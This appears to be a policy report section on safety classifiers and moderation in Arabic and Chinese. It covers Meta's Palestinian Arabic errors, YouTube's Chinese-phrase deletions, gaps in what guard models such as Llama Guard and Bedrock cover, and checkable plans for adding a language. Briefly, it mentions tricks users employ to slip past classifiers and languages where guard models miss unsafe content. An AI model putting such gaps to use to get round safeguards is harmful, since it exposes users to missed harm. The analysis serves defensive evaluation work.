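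BSR had asked only for an assessment, and Meta responded with a plan to add software that recognises a post's dialect. "Complete" therefore did not mean that Meta had a separate hostile-speech classifier for Palestinian Arabic. The dialect software can help send a post to a suitable reviewer, but it does not judge whether the post is harmful, so a hostile-speech classifier could remain just as inaccurate on Palestinian Arabic after Meta added the software.

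Meta launched its full routing system in November 2024, 26 months after BSR published its findings. The system identifies the dialect of a post and gives priority to moderators who are most likely to understand it. In 2023, after reviewing two years of data, Meta had concluded that routing would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise but would require a fundamental change to its systems. It improved some routing after war broke out in October 2023. On October 30, 2024, civil society groups complained in a joint letter that Meta had not done enough; Article 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) reproduces the letter.

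In its final update, in December 2025, Meta said it expected the system to reduce errors but gave no figures from before or after the launch, so outsiders do not know whether errors fell.

In September 2023, 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital rights group, welcomed the introduction of Meta's Hebrew classifier. The next month, Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for it to work properly, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). The classifier may still have worked on other content. A platform's coverage of a language therefore depends on which products and kinds of text its classifier screens, as well as on whether it has launched one.

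Meta may not have been able to measure the gap in its Hebrew moderation well either. Internal documents described in The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* indicate that the company did not check the accuracy of Hebrew moderation the way it did for Arabic.

Meta says it has fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations, is still working on one and will take no further action on four. It says it had already completed four of the 16 by September 2022, and its definition of "complete" also allows partial implementation. One of the four it will not pursue was to track how much hateful content attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, which Meta said it lacked the resources to do. Without such figures, a classifier could get worse at detecting antisemitism in Arabic without anyone noticing, because the overall amount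 of hate speech could stay the same.

### Stricter filters after October 7, 2023

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Meta made its automatic filters stricter, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). A manager said such comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that the first change lowered the threshold from 80% to 40%. The second lowered it to 25% for the Palestinian market, according to The Intercept.

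If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, four in five comments just above the usual threshold would be hostile, but only one in four just above the lowest threshold. In that case, most of the additional comments that the second change hid would have been harmless. BSR suspected that the classifier was less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, so its scores may not have been accurate probabilities. Meta may have accepted the false alarms to reduce missed threats during a war, but outsiders cannot tell how many false alarms or missed threats there were.

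The changes also applied to content other than comments. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision overturned Meta's removal of an Instagram video showing the aftermath of a strike on or near a Gaza hospital. According to the decision's text on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Meta intended its lower thresholds to be temporary but had not restored the old ones by December 11, 2023. However, Meta had withheld account strikes for some automatic removals, which reduced one of the harms that BSR had found in 2021.

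Some wrongful removals in this period did not result from a failure to understand Arabic. Instagram also hid a comment consisting of three Palestinian flag emojis. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company hid the flag in certain "offensive" contexts, but The Intercept found hidden comments that did not mention Hamas or any other banned group. The emoji comment contained no Arabic text, so the cause may have been the threshold, the surrounding discussion or how Meta applied its policy.

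Ynetnews reports that Instagram's automatic translation turned the Arabic word for "Palestinian" into "Palestinian terrorist" in English. This was not a classifier error, but the same mistake could enter machine-translated safety data.

### Deleted posts judged by Arabic speakers

In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted around the time of the 2021 crisis. They kept the 448 with complete text and details. Most came from Egypt and other countries, and only 4% from the Palestinian territories. Facebook had temporarily stopped 55% of the users from posting or commenting and suspended 9% of the accounts. It lifted the restriction on appeal in only 16 of the 448 cases.

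Ten Arab annotators then judged each post against an Arabic translation of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had removed them. They had to pass a test of 50 clear examples. The annotators found no violation in 59.4% of the judgements, and their own opinion was to keep the post in 71.2% of cases. All ten agreed that there was a violation in only 10% of the posts, and all ten agreed that there was none in 28%.

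If the annotators were right, about 41% of these removals were correct (the precision). The false-positive rate can't be calculated, because the study includes no harmless posts that Facebook left online. The 41% figure is also unlikely to represent Facebook's removals in general. The researchers recruited participants through one author's Facebook account during a public campaign against the company, and 93% of participants considered Facebook highly biased.

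The disagreement was partly about policy. The annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about posts that insulted Jews, Indians or atheists, but not about posts that supported Palestinian armed groups. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and added that Palestine would win. The annotators read it as a prayer for a dead man, but Facebook may have treated it as praise of a terrorist. If so, a more accurate Arabic classifier would remove more such posts, because it would apply the same rule more consistently. In December 2023, Human Rights Watch also identified four causes of censorship and listed flaws in Meta's policies first, especially its policy on dangerous organisations.

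Magdy and colleagues did not ask people outside the Arab world to judge the posts, so they cannot tell whether Arab users interpret the rules differently from other users, or whether users everywhere disagree with how Facebook applies them.

### Moderators and annotators in North Africa

Elswah studied moderation in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Between March and May 2024, she interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators and six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at Meta, TikTok, YouTube or Twitter (now X). She also held five focus groups and surveyed 111 internet users in the three countries.

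Moderators at Meta and TikTok told Elswah that they received posts from any Arab country, regardless of which dialect they spoke themselves. This often led to mistakes. The word قرعة, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One TikTok moderator had to review about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each, which left little time to look up unfamiliar expressions. The interviews took place before Meta launched its routing system, so its practice may have changed since.

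Researchers who work on Maghrebi Arabic told Elswah that companies also use annotators who do not speak the dialects to label training data, which makes the labels inconsistent. The data also contains too little Arabic in Latin letters and too few messages that mix Arabic with French. A researcher at a social media company said that models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic performed worse than those trained on Modern Standard Arabic. This agrees with BSR's explanation for Palestinian Arabic, although neither study reports error rates.

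Some mistakes affect expressions that nearly every Arabic speaker knows. Content creators noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but it also appears in terrorist propaganda. One researcher suggested that nobody on the team had known enough to prevent this during training. Former employees of several companies said that the engineers who built the classifiers were not required to know the language.

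Local rules can also confuse moderators. TikTok divided the Arab world into three regions with separate policies and lists of slurs, and later combined two of the regions. A woman in short sleeves broke the rules in the region that included the Gulf, Sudan and Yemen, but not in the other two. Moderators found it hard to remember the differences, and experienced ones wrote their own guide for new colleagues. Annotators of safety data could have the same difficulty.

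Users have learned to avoid automatic moderation by writing Arabic without its dots, adding spaces or replacing letters with numbers. People can still read the result, but a classifier may miss it, as with Chinese homophones. Some users do this to discuss Palestine without losing their audience, but the same methods could be used to hide a threat.

About 41% of those surveyed said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, and most blamed politics. The sample was small and self-selected, so the survey cannot confirm the reason or show how common such removals are. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) compares the North African findings with similar studies of Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, but warns that each language has its own history and features, so a solution for Tamil may not work for Moroccan Arabic.

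### YouTube and two Chinese phrases

In May 2020, journalists reported that YouTube was automatically deleting comments that contained either of two Chinese phrases. One was 共匪 ("communist bandit"), an old insult for Chinese communists. The other was 五毛, literally "fifty cents", a mocking name for people paid to defend the Chinese government online. When Business Insider reporters tested the phrases, YouTube deleted their comments in less than 25 seconds, regardless of the surrounding words. Engadget reported that English translations and romanized versions stayed online.

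YouTube attributed the deletion of comments criticizing the Chinese government to an error in its enforcement systems. It denied that a policy change was responsible but did not explain how the error arose, OSnews reports. The next day, the company said that its systems had failed to consider the context and that it had introduced a fix, according to Tubefilter's *Deletion Of Comments Criticizing Chinese Government Was A Contextual Error, YouTube Says* (2020).

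Nobody outside YouTube established whether the deletions came from a list of banned phrases or a classifier that had learned to associate those phrases with abuse. Either could delete a comment regardless of context. The reports did not show that anyone had set out to protect the Communist Party. Gizmodo's *YouTube is accidentally censoring anti-Chinese Communist Party terms* notes that YouTube was relying more on automation in 2020. The pandemic may have made the problem worse, but it cannot have started it, because users first complained in October 2019.

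The error was easy to reproduce because it depended on two exact phrases. Developers of a guard model could run a similar test before release by putting each politically charged phrase into an insult, a neutral question and a news report, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. If the model flags every Chinese sentence but only the English insult, it is probably reacting to the Chinese phrase regardless of context.

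### From social media posts to chatbot conversations

There seems to be no comparable public record of a guard model's errors in an Arabic or Chinese chatbot, even from 2025 or 2026. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so other people do not notice when an answer disappears. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the guard model or the language model. Missed harm is even harder to see, because a person who wanted dangerous instructions has little reason to report getting them.

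The platform cases are still relevant to guard models when the error comes from the labels, the threshold or the classifier's response to a particular expression. If annotators misunderstand Moroccan Arabic, a guard model trained on their labels will make errors, just as a social media classifier would.

Other findings apply mainly to social media, because chatbots generally have no hashtags, public reach or coordinated complaints against other users' posts. Chatbot users also expect an answer within seconds, so the company cannot send each doubtful message to a Palestinian or Tunisian reviewer before replying. Identifying the dialect could still help, because the system could then use a different threshold or a classifier trained on that dialect.

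## How developers document and schedule missing languages

Meta does not list Arabic or Chinese as a supported language for Llama Guard, and the games platform Roblox does not list either for its voice classifier. Neither company's list gives a date for adding them. Amazon and Mistral AI list both languages for their moderation systems. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Content Safety lists Chinese but not Arabic.

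| System | Arabic | Chinese | What the developer did in the listed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Not listed | Not listed | Collected training data from people and from models |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Not listed | Listed | Trained and tested its models |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | Listed | Listed | Tuned and tested for Arabic and simplified Chinese, only tested for traditional Chinese |
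| Mistral AI's moderation model | Listed | Listed | Trained the model |
| Roblox's voice classifier | Not listed | Not listed | Trained the model and calibrated its scores |

### Llama Guard's conflicting statements

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai as the languages that Llama Guard 3 supports. Meta's statements about Llama Guard 4 conflict. The model card lists the same text languages, but the page that hosts the model has a language tag only for English. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* adds that the model is optimised for English and that the text in a prompt should be in English. This advice appears in a passage about images, so it may apply only to prompts that combine text with an image. Developers who use other languages have to test their systems themselves.

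All these statements leave out Arabic and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 caught only 23% of the unsafe Arabic responses in SalamahBench, but Meta had not claimed that the model supported Arabic. Customers cannot tell this from the output, because the model labels Arabic text "safe" or "unsafe" just as it does English text.

### Amazon's two levels of support

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, distinguishes two levels of language support in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. "Optimized and supported" means that AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models for a language, while "supported" means that it has only tested them. The Standard tier's content filters cover 84 languages and script variants, 17 of which are optimized.

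AWS's list of supported languages contains no test results, so customers know that AWS has tested the filters in a "supported" language but not how well they performed. AWS strongly recommends that customers test the filters in their own languages, and warns that the filters are ineffective in unlisted languages.

Support also depends on the feature and the price tier.

| Feature | Arabic | Chinese |
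|---|---|---|
| Content filters, Standard tier | Optimized | Simplified optimized, traditional tested only |
| Content filters, Classic tier | Not listed | Not listed |
| Topics that the customer chooses to block, Standard tier | Optimized | Simplified optimized, traditional and pinyin tested only |
| Filters for personal information | Optimized | Optimized, with no variety named |
| Lists of blocked words | Not listed | Not listed |
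| Checks of answers against a source text | Not listed | Not listed |

A company could truthfully advertise that its Arabic chatbot uses Amazon Bedrock Guardrails while running the Classic tier, which covers only English, French and Spanish. The choice of tier might explain why Amazon's filter failed on Chinese in the benchmark that Mustafa and Wu cite, though an older version could have done as badly.

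The list has separate entries for Russian and Bulgarian in Latin letters and, under blocked topics, for Chinese in Latin letters (pinyin). But it has no entry for Arabizi, any Arabic dialect or Cantonese. "Arabic: optimized" could mean that AWS tuned its models on several dialects or only on Modern Standard Arabic.

### Roblox's seven new languages

Roblox's classifier screens speech in voice chat, and its first version covered only English. In 2025 the company added Spanish, German, French, Portuguese, Italian, Korean and Japanese, as it announced in *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model*.

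The new version catches 59.1% of the violations in English voice chat when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless speech. The previous version caught 30.9%. Roblox gives no figures for the seven new languages. The announcement calls 59.1% the "overall" recall in one passage, which could be mistaken for an average across all eight languages, but its opening summary specifies English.

Roblox used software to transcribe more than 100,000 hours of speech, then labelled the transcripts with its text classifier. Transcripts miss some of what happens in a voice conversation, so Roblox trained the model further on examples that people had labelled. It does not mention whether these people were native speakers of each language. Roblox calibrated the scores separately for each language, which helps prevent one threshold from being much stricter in Korean than in English.

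This method would be harder to use for Arabic. People mostly speak dialect in voice chat, so Roblox would first need transcription software and a text classifier that handle Moroccan or Gulf Arabic. If the software transcribed a Moroccan insult as a harmless Standard Arabic word, the voice classifier would learn the wrong label. Cantonese could cause the same problem for a system built for Mandarin.

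### Plans without dates

The lists from Meta, AWS and Roblox give no reasons for missing languages and do not include information on whether native speakers must review the classifier before a developer adds a language. None includes a general policy on deferring languages. A developer may have given a reason elsewhere, such as in release notes or a reply to a customer, but readers cannot tell from the lists whether a missing language is planned or has never been considered.

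Plans for safety tests can be just as vague. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how language models respond to harmful requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), AILuminate covers English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Arabic is in neither group. The Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives no dates for the additions, so readers cannot tell from its account whether any of them is late.

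This affects Llama Guard indirectly, because Meta based the model's harm categories on MLCommons' categories. The prompts and responses from an Arabic version of AILuminate could be used to build a test of a classifier's error rate, which the benchmark itself would not measure.

*Breaking language barriers in online safety*, from the child-safety industry group Tech Coalition, describes the development of a Korean classifier that detects grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child to abuse them. The developers labelled more than four million lines of English conversation, and a member company translated them into Korean with its own system. The classifier is now in internal testing.

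The Tech Coalition calls the early results promising but gives no error rates or release date. It says cultural nuances are difficult to capture but does not make review by Korean speakers a condition of release. Meta's follow-up to the BSR recommendations included dates but also lacked error rates.

### Recommendations from industry and promises from New Delhi

On July 7, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on testing whether AI systems help people with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of its advice would also suit ordinary safety classifiers.

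No developer can test thousands of languages in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get full testing, a second group would get basic testing, and languages with little digital text would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding. Developers would assign languages to tiers based on number of speakers, diversity of scripts and language families, available data, and how active hostile groups are. Jailbreak tests would cover more languages, since an attacker can use any language the model can process, even one with few ordinary users.

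Arabic and Chinese would probably qualify for the first tier on most of these criteria, but the Forum does not assign any language to a tier. It also sets no error rate for the minimum level of safety, so two developers could both claim to meet it with classifiers that have very different error rates.

Its more specific advice on reporting is that developers should publish results by language and, where relevant, by dialect or script, and validate LLM judges separately in each language. It also advises them to test the language model and the complete product separately. Otherwise, when a harmful answer in Arabic reaches the user, developers cannot tell whether the model, the guard model or both failed.

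Some of the Forum's points help explain why developers might delay covering a language. A reviewer of CBRN prompts needs both subject expertise and native fluency, and few people have both. Export controls can restrict who may see the technical content, so a company might find a qualified Arabic-speaking chemist and be unable to show her the prompts. Using translators and annotation platforms also creates more places where dangerous details could leak.

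On February 19, 2026, at an international summit in India, a group of AI developers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which include a promise about multilingual testing. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with several Indian companies.

One of the two commitments is to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. The other, Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, is to strengthen the testing of AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. Companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for this purpose, according to the Indian ministry's description quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and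 good' endorsed at global summit*.

Both commitments are voluntary. According to the consultancy The Asia Group, companies are to publish the data on AI use by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, but the pledge on languages has no deadline. The consultancy expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement on AI governance.

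Neither the brief nor the commitments require anyone to add a language to a safety classifier. The brief only recommends practices. The commitments are a public promise, but they concern testing, and a company could keep that promise even if its tests showed that its classifier fails in Arabic. If "under-represented" means rarely tested, Chinese may not qualify, since it was the most common non-English language in the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed.

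Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), researchers from civil society groups and universities, welcome the pledge in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluators to test the systems, and they want companies to regularly publish detailed results of their own tests and tell the communities they consult what has improved. Without published results, outsiders cannot check whether the pledge has changed anything for Arabic speakers.

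### Translating into English first

While a language is missing, a company can translate each message into English and give the result to an English classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a system that works this way:

1. A language detector sends English messages straight to the classifier and all others to a translation model.
2. The translation model, which covers 132 languages, turns the message into English.
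3. The classifier, a small language model, writes a short assessment of the English text and then labels it as safe or unsafe.

The classifier correctly labeled 97% of the English texts in the test, but the whole system correctly labeled only 70% across the other languages. The false-negative rate rose from 4% to 35% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 23%. Upadhayay and Behzadan trace the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

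Translation did not consistently help, even in languages with plenty of text. X-Guard, which translates text before classifying it, was 70% accurate in French, while Llama Guard 3, which classifies French directly, was 87% accurate. X-Guard also did worse in Spanish and Italian, but better in Hindi, Thai, German and Portuguese. A company that already has a good multilingual classifier could therefore lose accuracy by translating first.

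X-Guard probably does better in Arabic and Chinese than its average of 70%. Both were among the 50 languages that its translation model originally covered, and the model translated those much better than the languages that the researchers added. The model dates from 2020, and a newer one would probably translate better. But the researchers made the test by translating 500 English texts into the other languages, so X-Guard only had to translate them back. Messages that Arabic speakers write themselves, with slang and dialect, could be harder.

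X-Guard did have an advantage over Llama Guard 3 on prompts that mixed languages. The test prompts put a question in one language between two harmless questions, using Arabic, Persian, Nepali, Maithili and Vietnamese. Of 100 such prompts, half of them harmful, X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 62%. X-Guard detects this pattern and translates the questions one by one, so the result may not extend to messages that mix languages within a sentence.

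Upadhayay and Behzadan call the system a proof of concept. The translator can introduce errors of its own, and even a perfect English classifier will miss a threat that the translation has softened. Translation also takes time and computing power, and a company that uses an outside translation service has to send it private conversations.

### Using another guard model or a written policy

Another guard model may already cover the missing language. For example, a company that uses Llama Guard for English messages could send its Arabic messages to NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier or to Qwen3Guard.

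The company would then have two sets of harm categories, and the same request might be acceptable in English but not in Arabic. The second model would also need testing on the company's own messages. In SalamahBench, PolyGuard missed nearly all the unsafe responses, although its developers had trained it on Arabic. Running two classifiers and blocking whatever either one flags would catch more harm, but if each flags 5% of harmless messages, the combination would block between 5% and 10% of them.

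A third option is to give a general model a written policy and ask whether each message or answer complies with it. The company can then add a local rule without training a new classifier. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, by Pakzad and Nissani, tests this for chatbots that advise asylum seekers. Generic safety rules may, for example, permit an answer that tells a political refugee to contact the embassy of the country they fled, which could expose them to persecution.

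Pakzad and Nissani wrote the same policy in English and Farsi. They asked three language models 30 questions in both languages and had three guardrails judge the answers. A verdict should not depend on the language of the policy, so any large difference between verdicts under the English and Farsi versions is an error. They did not test Arabic or Chinese.

| Guardrail | What counted as a large difference | Share of answers, by language model |
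|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | At least 2 points on a five-point scale | 0–3% |
| Glider | At least 2 points on a five-point scale | 36–53% |
| GPT-5-nano | A change between "complies" and "violates" | 10–21% |

In one case, GPT-5-nano flagged 11 violations among a model's 30 English answers when it used the English policy, and three when it used the Farsi one. The human evaluator found none. FlowJudge was consistent, but it gave nearly everything high scores, so it may have missed the same problems in both languages.

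Glider's written explanations were also unreliable. One included criticism of terms that did not appear in the answer, and another included an unsupported assumption that the user was Syrian. Such mistakes were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

The test was small, and only one person, a Farsi-speaking author, judged the answers. Glider and FlowJudge ran once each because repeated runs took too much time and memory, so some of the differences may be random. A company that wanted to run the guardrail several times on every message would face similar time and memory demands.

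*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes the larger evaluation that the policy drew on. Native speakers scored answers to 120 pairs of scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. The resulting policies exist only in English and Farsi, so it is unknown whether an Arabic policy would produce the same verdicts as an English one.

Web search could help a guardrail check facts, such as whether a legal aid group exists. At a conference in June 2026, 35 participants compared judges with and without such tools, and the verdicts agreed in 90% of cases. The benefit depended on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in every run and GPT-5 Nano rarely did. Each search also delays the answer.

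### Human review and restricted service

Human reviewers are too slow for most live chats, but they can handle appeals, repeated warnings about the same account and random checks. The company needs reviewers who know the dialect, and it may not have had any when it left the language out.

Restricting the service protects more reliably. A company could switch off open-ended chat in Arabic and offer only prepared answers, or keep ordinary conversation and disable riskier functions such as image generation. Leaving Arabic out of the menus is not enough, because a language model that understands Arabic will still answer Arabic messages.

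The system therefore has to recognise an unsupported language and decline to continue. A detector trained on Arabic script may miss Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), and one that expects a single language per message may miss a harmful Arabic phrase in an English sentence. Declining also means that someone who speaks only Arabic loses the whole service because of a small number of harmful messages, and may turn to a chatbot with no safeguards.

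### Waiting or releasing early

Developers who want to delay support for a language can argue that a weak classifier does more harm than a gap they disclose. Customers who see "Arabic" on a list of supported languages may relax their other precautions. A high false-positive rate would also block many harmless messages from speakers of that language.

The argument for an early release is that some protection is better than none, and that real messages help the developer fix the classifier. Developers already release imperfect classifiers in English, so waiting for near-perfect results in Arabic would hold Arabic to a higher standard. For example, the first version of Roblox's voice classifier missed 69% of violations in English, and a later version missed 41%.

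In an invented example, a chatbot will receive 600,000 Arabic messages over the next six months, and 1% of them will be harmful. An early Arabic classifier misses 40% of harmful messages and flags 4% of harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it misses 70% and flags 0.3%.

| Choice for the six months | Harmful messages passed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 6,000 | 0 |
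| Early classifier, normal threshold | 2,400 | 23,760 |
| Early classifier, high threshold | 4,200 | 1,782 |

At the normal threshold, the classifier stops 3,600 harmful messages and blocks 6.6 harmless ones for each harmful one. At the high threshold, it stops only 1,800 but blocks about one harmless message for each. The high threshold may be better for insults, where a miss does limited damage. For instructions on making a weapon, the company might accept far more false alarms.

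The value of an early release also depends on what the company would do without it. If the chatbot would answer Arabic messages anyway, the classifier at its normal threshold blocks 3,600 harmful messages. If the company opens Arabic chat only because the developer now lists Arabic, this false assurance lets through 2,400 harmful messages that would otherwise have been stopped, so releasing the partly effective classifier does net harm.

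An early release also provides better data on false alarms than on missed harm, since few users report a dangerous answer. The developer can collect much of this data without blocking anyone by running the classifier silently and comparing its predictions with native speakers' labels. In the example, the classifier would flag 27,360 messages at the normal threshold. Reading them all at one a minute would take 456 hours, so the reviewers would probably read only a sample. The silent trial gives no protection while it lasts, so it best suits a service that already has another safeguard.

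Early release makes most sense if Arabic speakers are already using the system and the developer publishes the error rates and keeps its other precautions. Waiting makes more sense if the service can stay closed or restricted in the meantime. In either case, customers need to know what coverage is missing and how long the gap will last.

### What a checkable deferral contains

A statement such as "more languages coming soon" can never turn out to be false because it sets no deadline. A plan to add a language later needs six things for outsiders to be able to check it, and the invented example below includes them for Moroccan Arabic.

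| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap | The classifier covers prompts in Modern Standard Arabic. It does not cover prompts in Moroccan Arabic, in Arabic or Latin letters. |
| Interim protection | The chatbot gives only prepared answers to messages in Moroccan Arabic. Native speakers check a random sample of messages every week for any that the language detector missed. |
| Required evidence | On new prompts that Moroccans have written and labelled, the false-negative rate is below 15% and the false-positive rate below 3%, including the margin of error. |
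| Owner | The head of the moderation team |
| Date | March 31, 2027 |
| If the date passes | The restriction stays. The company publishes its latest results and the reason for the delay, and an executive outside the team has to approve a new date. |

Developers need to describe each gap specifically because support can differ by dialect, script and feature. AWS, for instance, optimises its content filters for Arabic but does not list Arabic as supported for blocked words. Developers who defer support for a language should also state whether the delay applies to prompts, responses or both.

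A company that protects users in a missing language with a temporary measure, such as translating into English, should publish that measure's error rates in that language. X-Guard's results show how much accuracy a company can lose by translating first, so the use of translation does not establish that users are safe.

The evidence required for release should include native-speaker review. Otherwise, a developer could translate an English test into Moroccan Arabic, get a good score from an LLM judge and declare the work complete. The developer should set the error limits before seeing the results and choose a sample large enough to give a useful margin of error. The limits can differ by category, since a missed insult matters less than missed instructions for a weapon.

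The owner has to be able to hire reviewers and delay a release, because an engineer who can do neither cannot ensure the deadline is met. The last item matters most if the work is late. Without it, the easiest choice is to extend the date quietly or to add the language to the list with whatever classifier exists.

Attackers can already look for weak spots without such a statement, because support lists reveal which languages are missing and anyone can try an Arabic prompt. The Frontier Model Forum proposes publishing methods and aggregate results while keeping dangerous test items private, and a developer can do the same when it defers a language. If even the error rate would help attackers too much, the developer has a strong reason to restrict the service until it has fixed the classifier.
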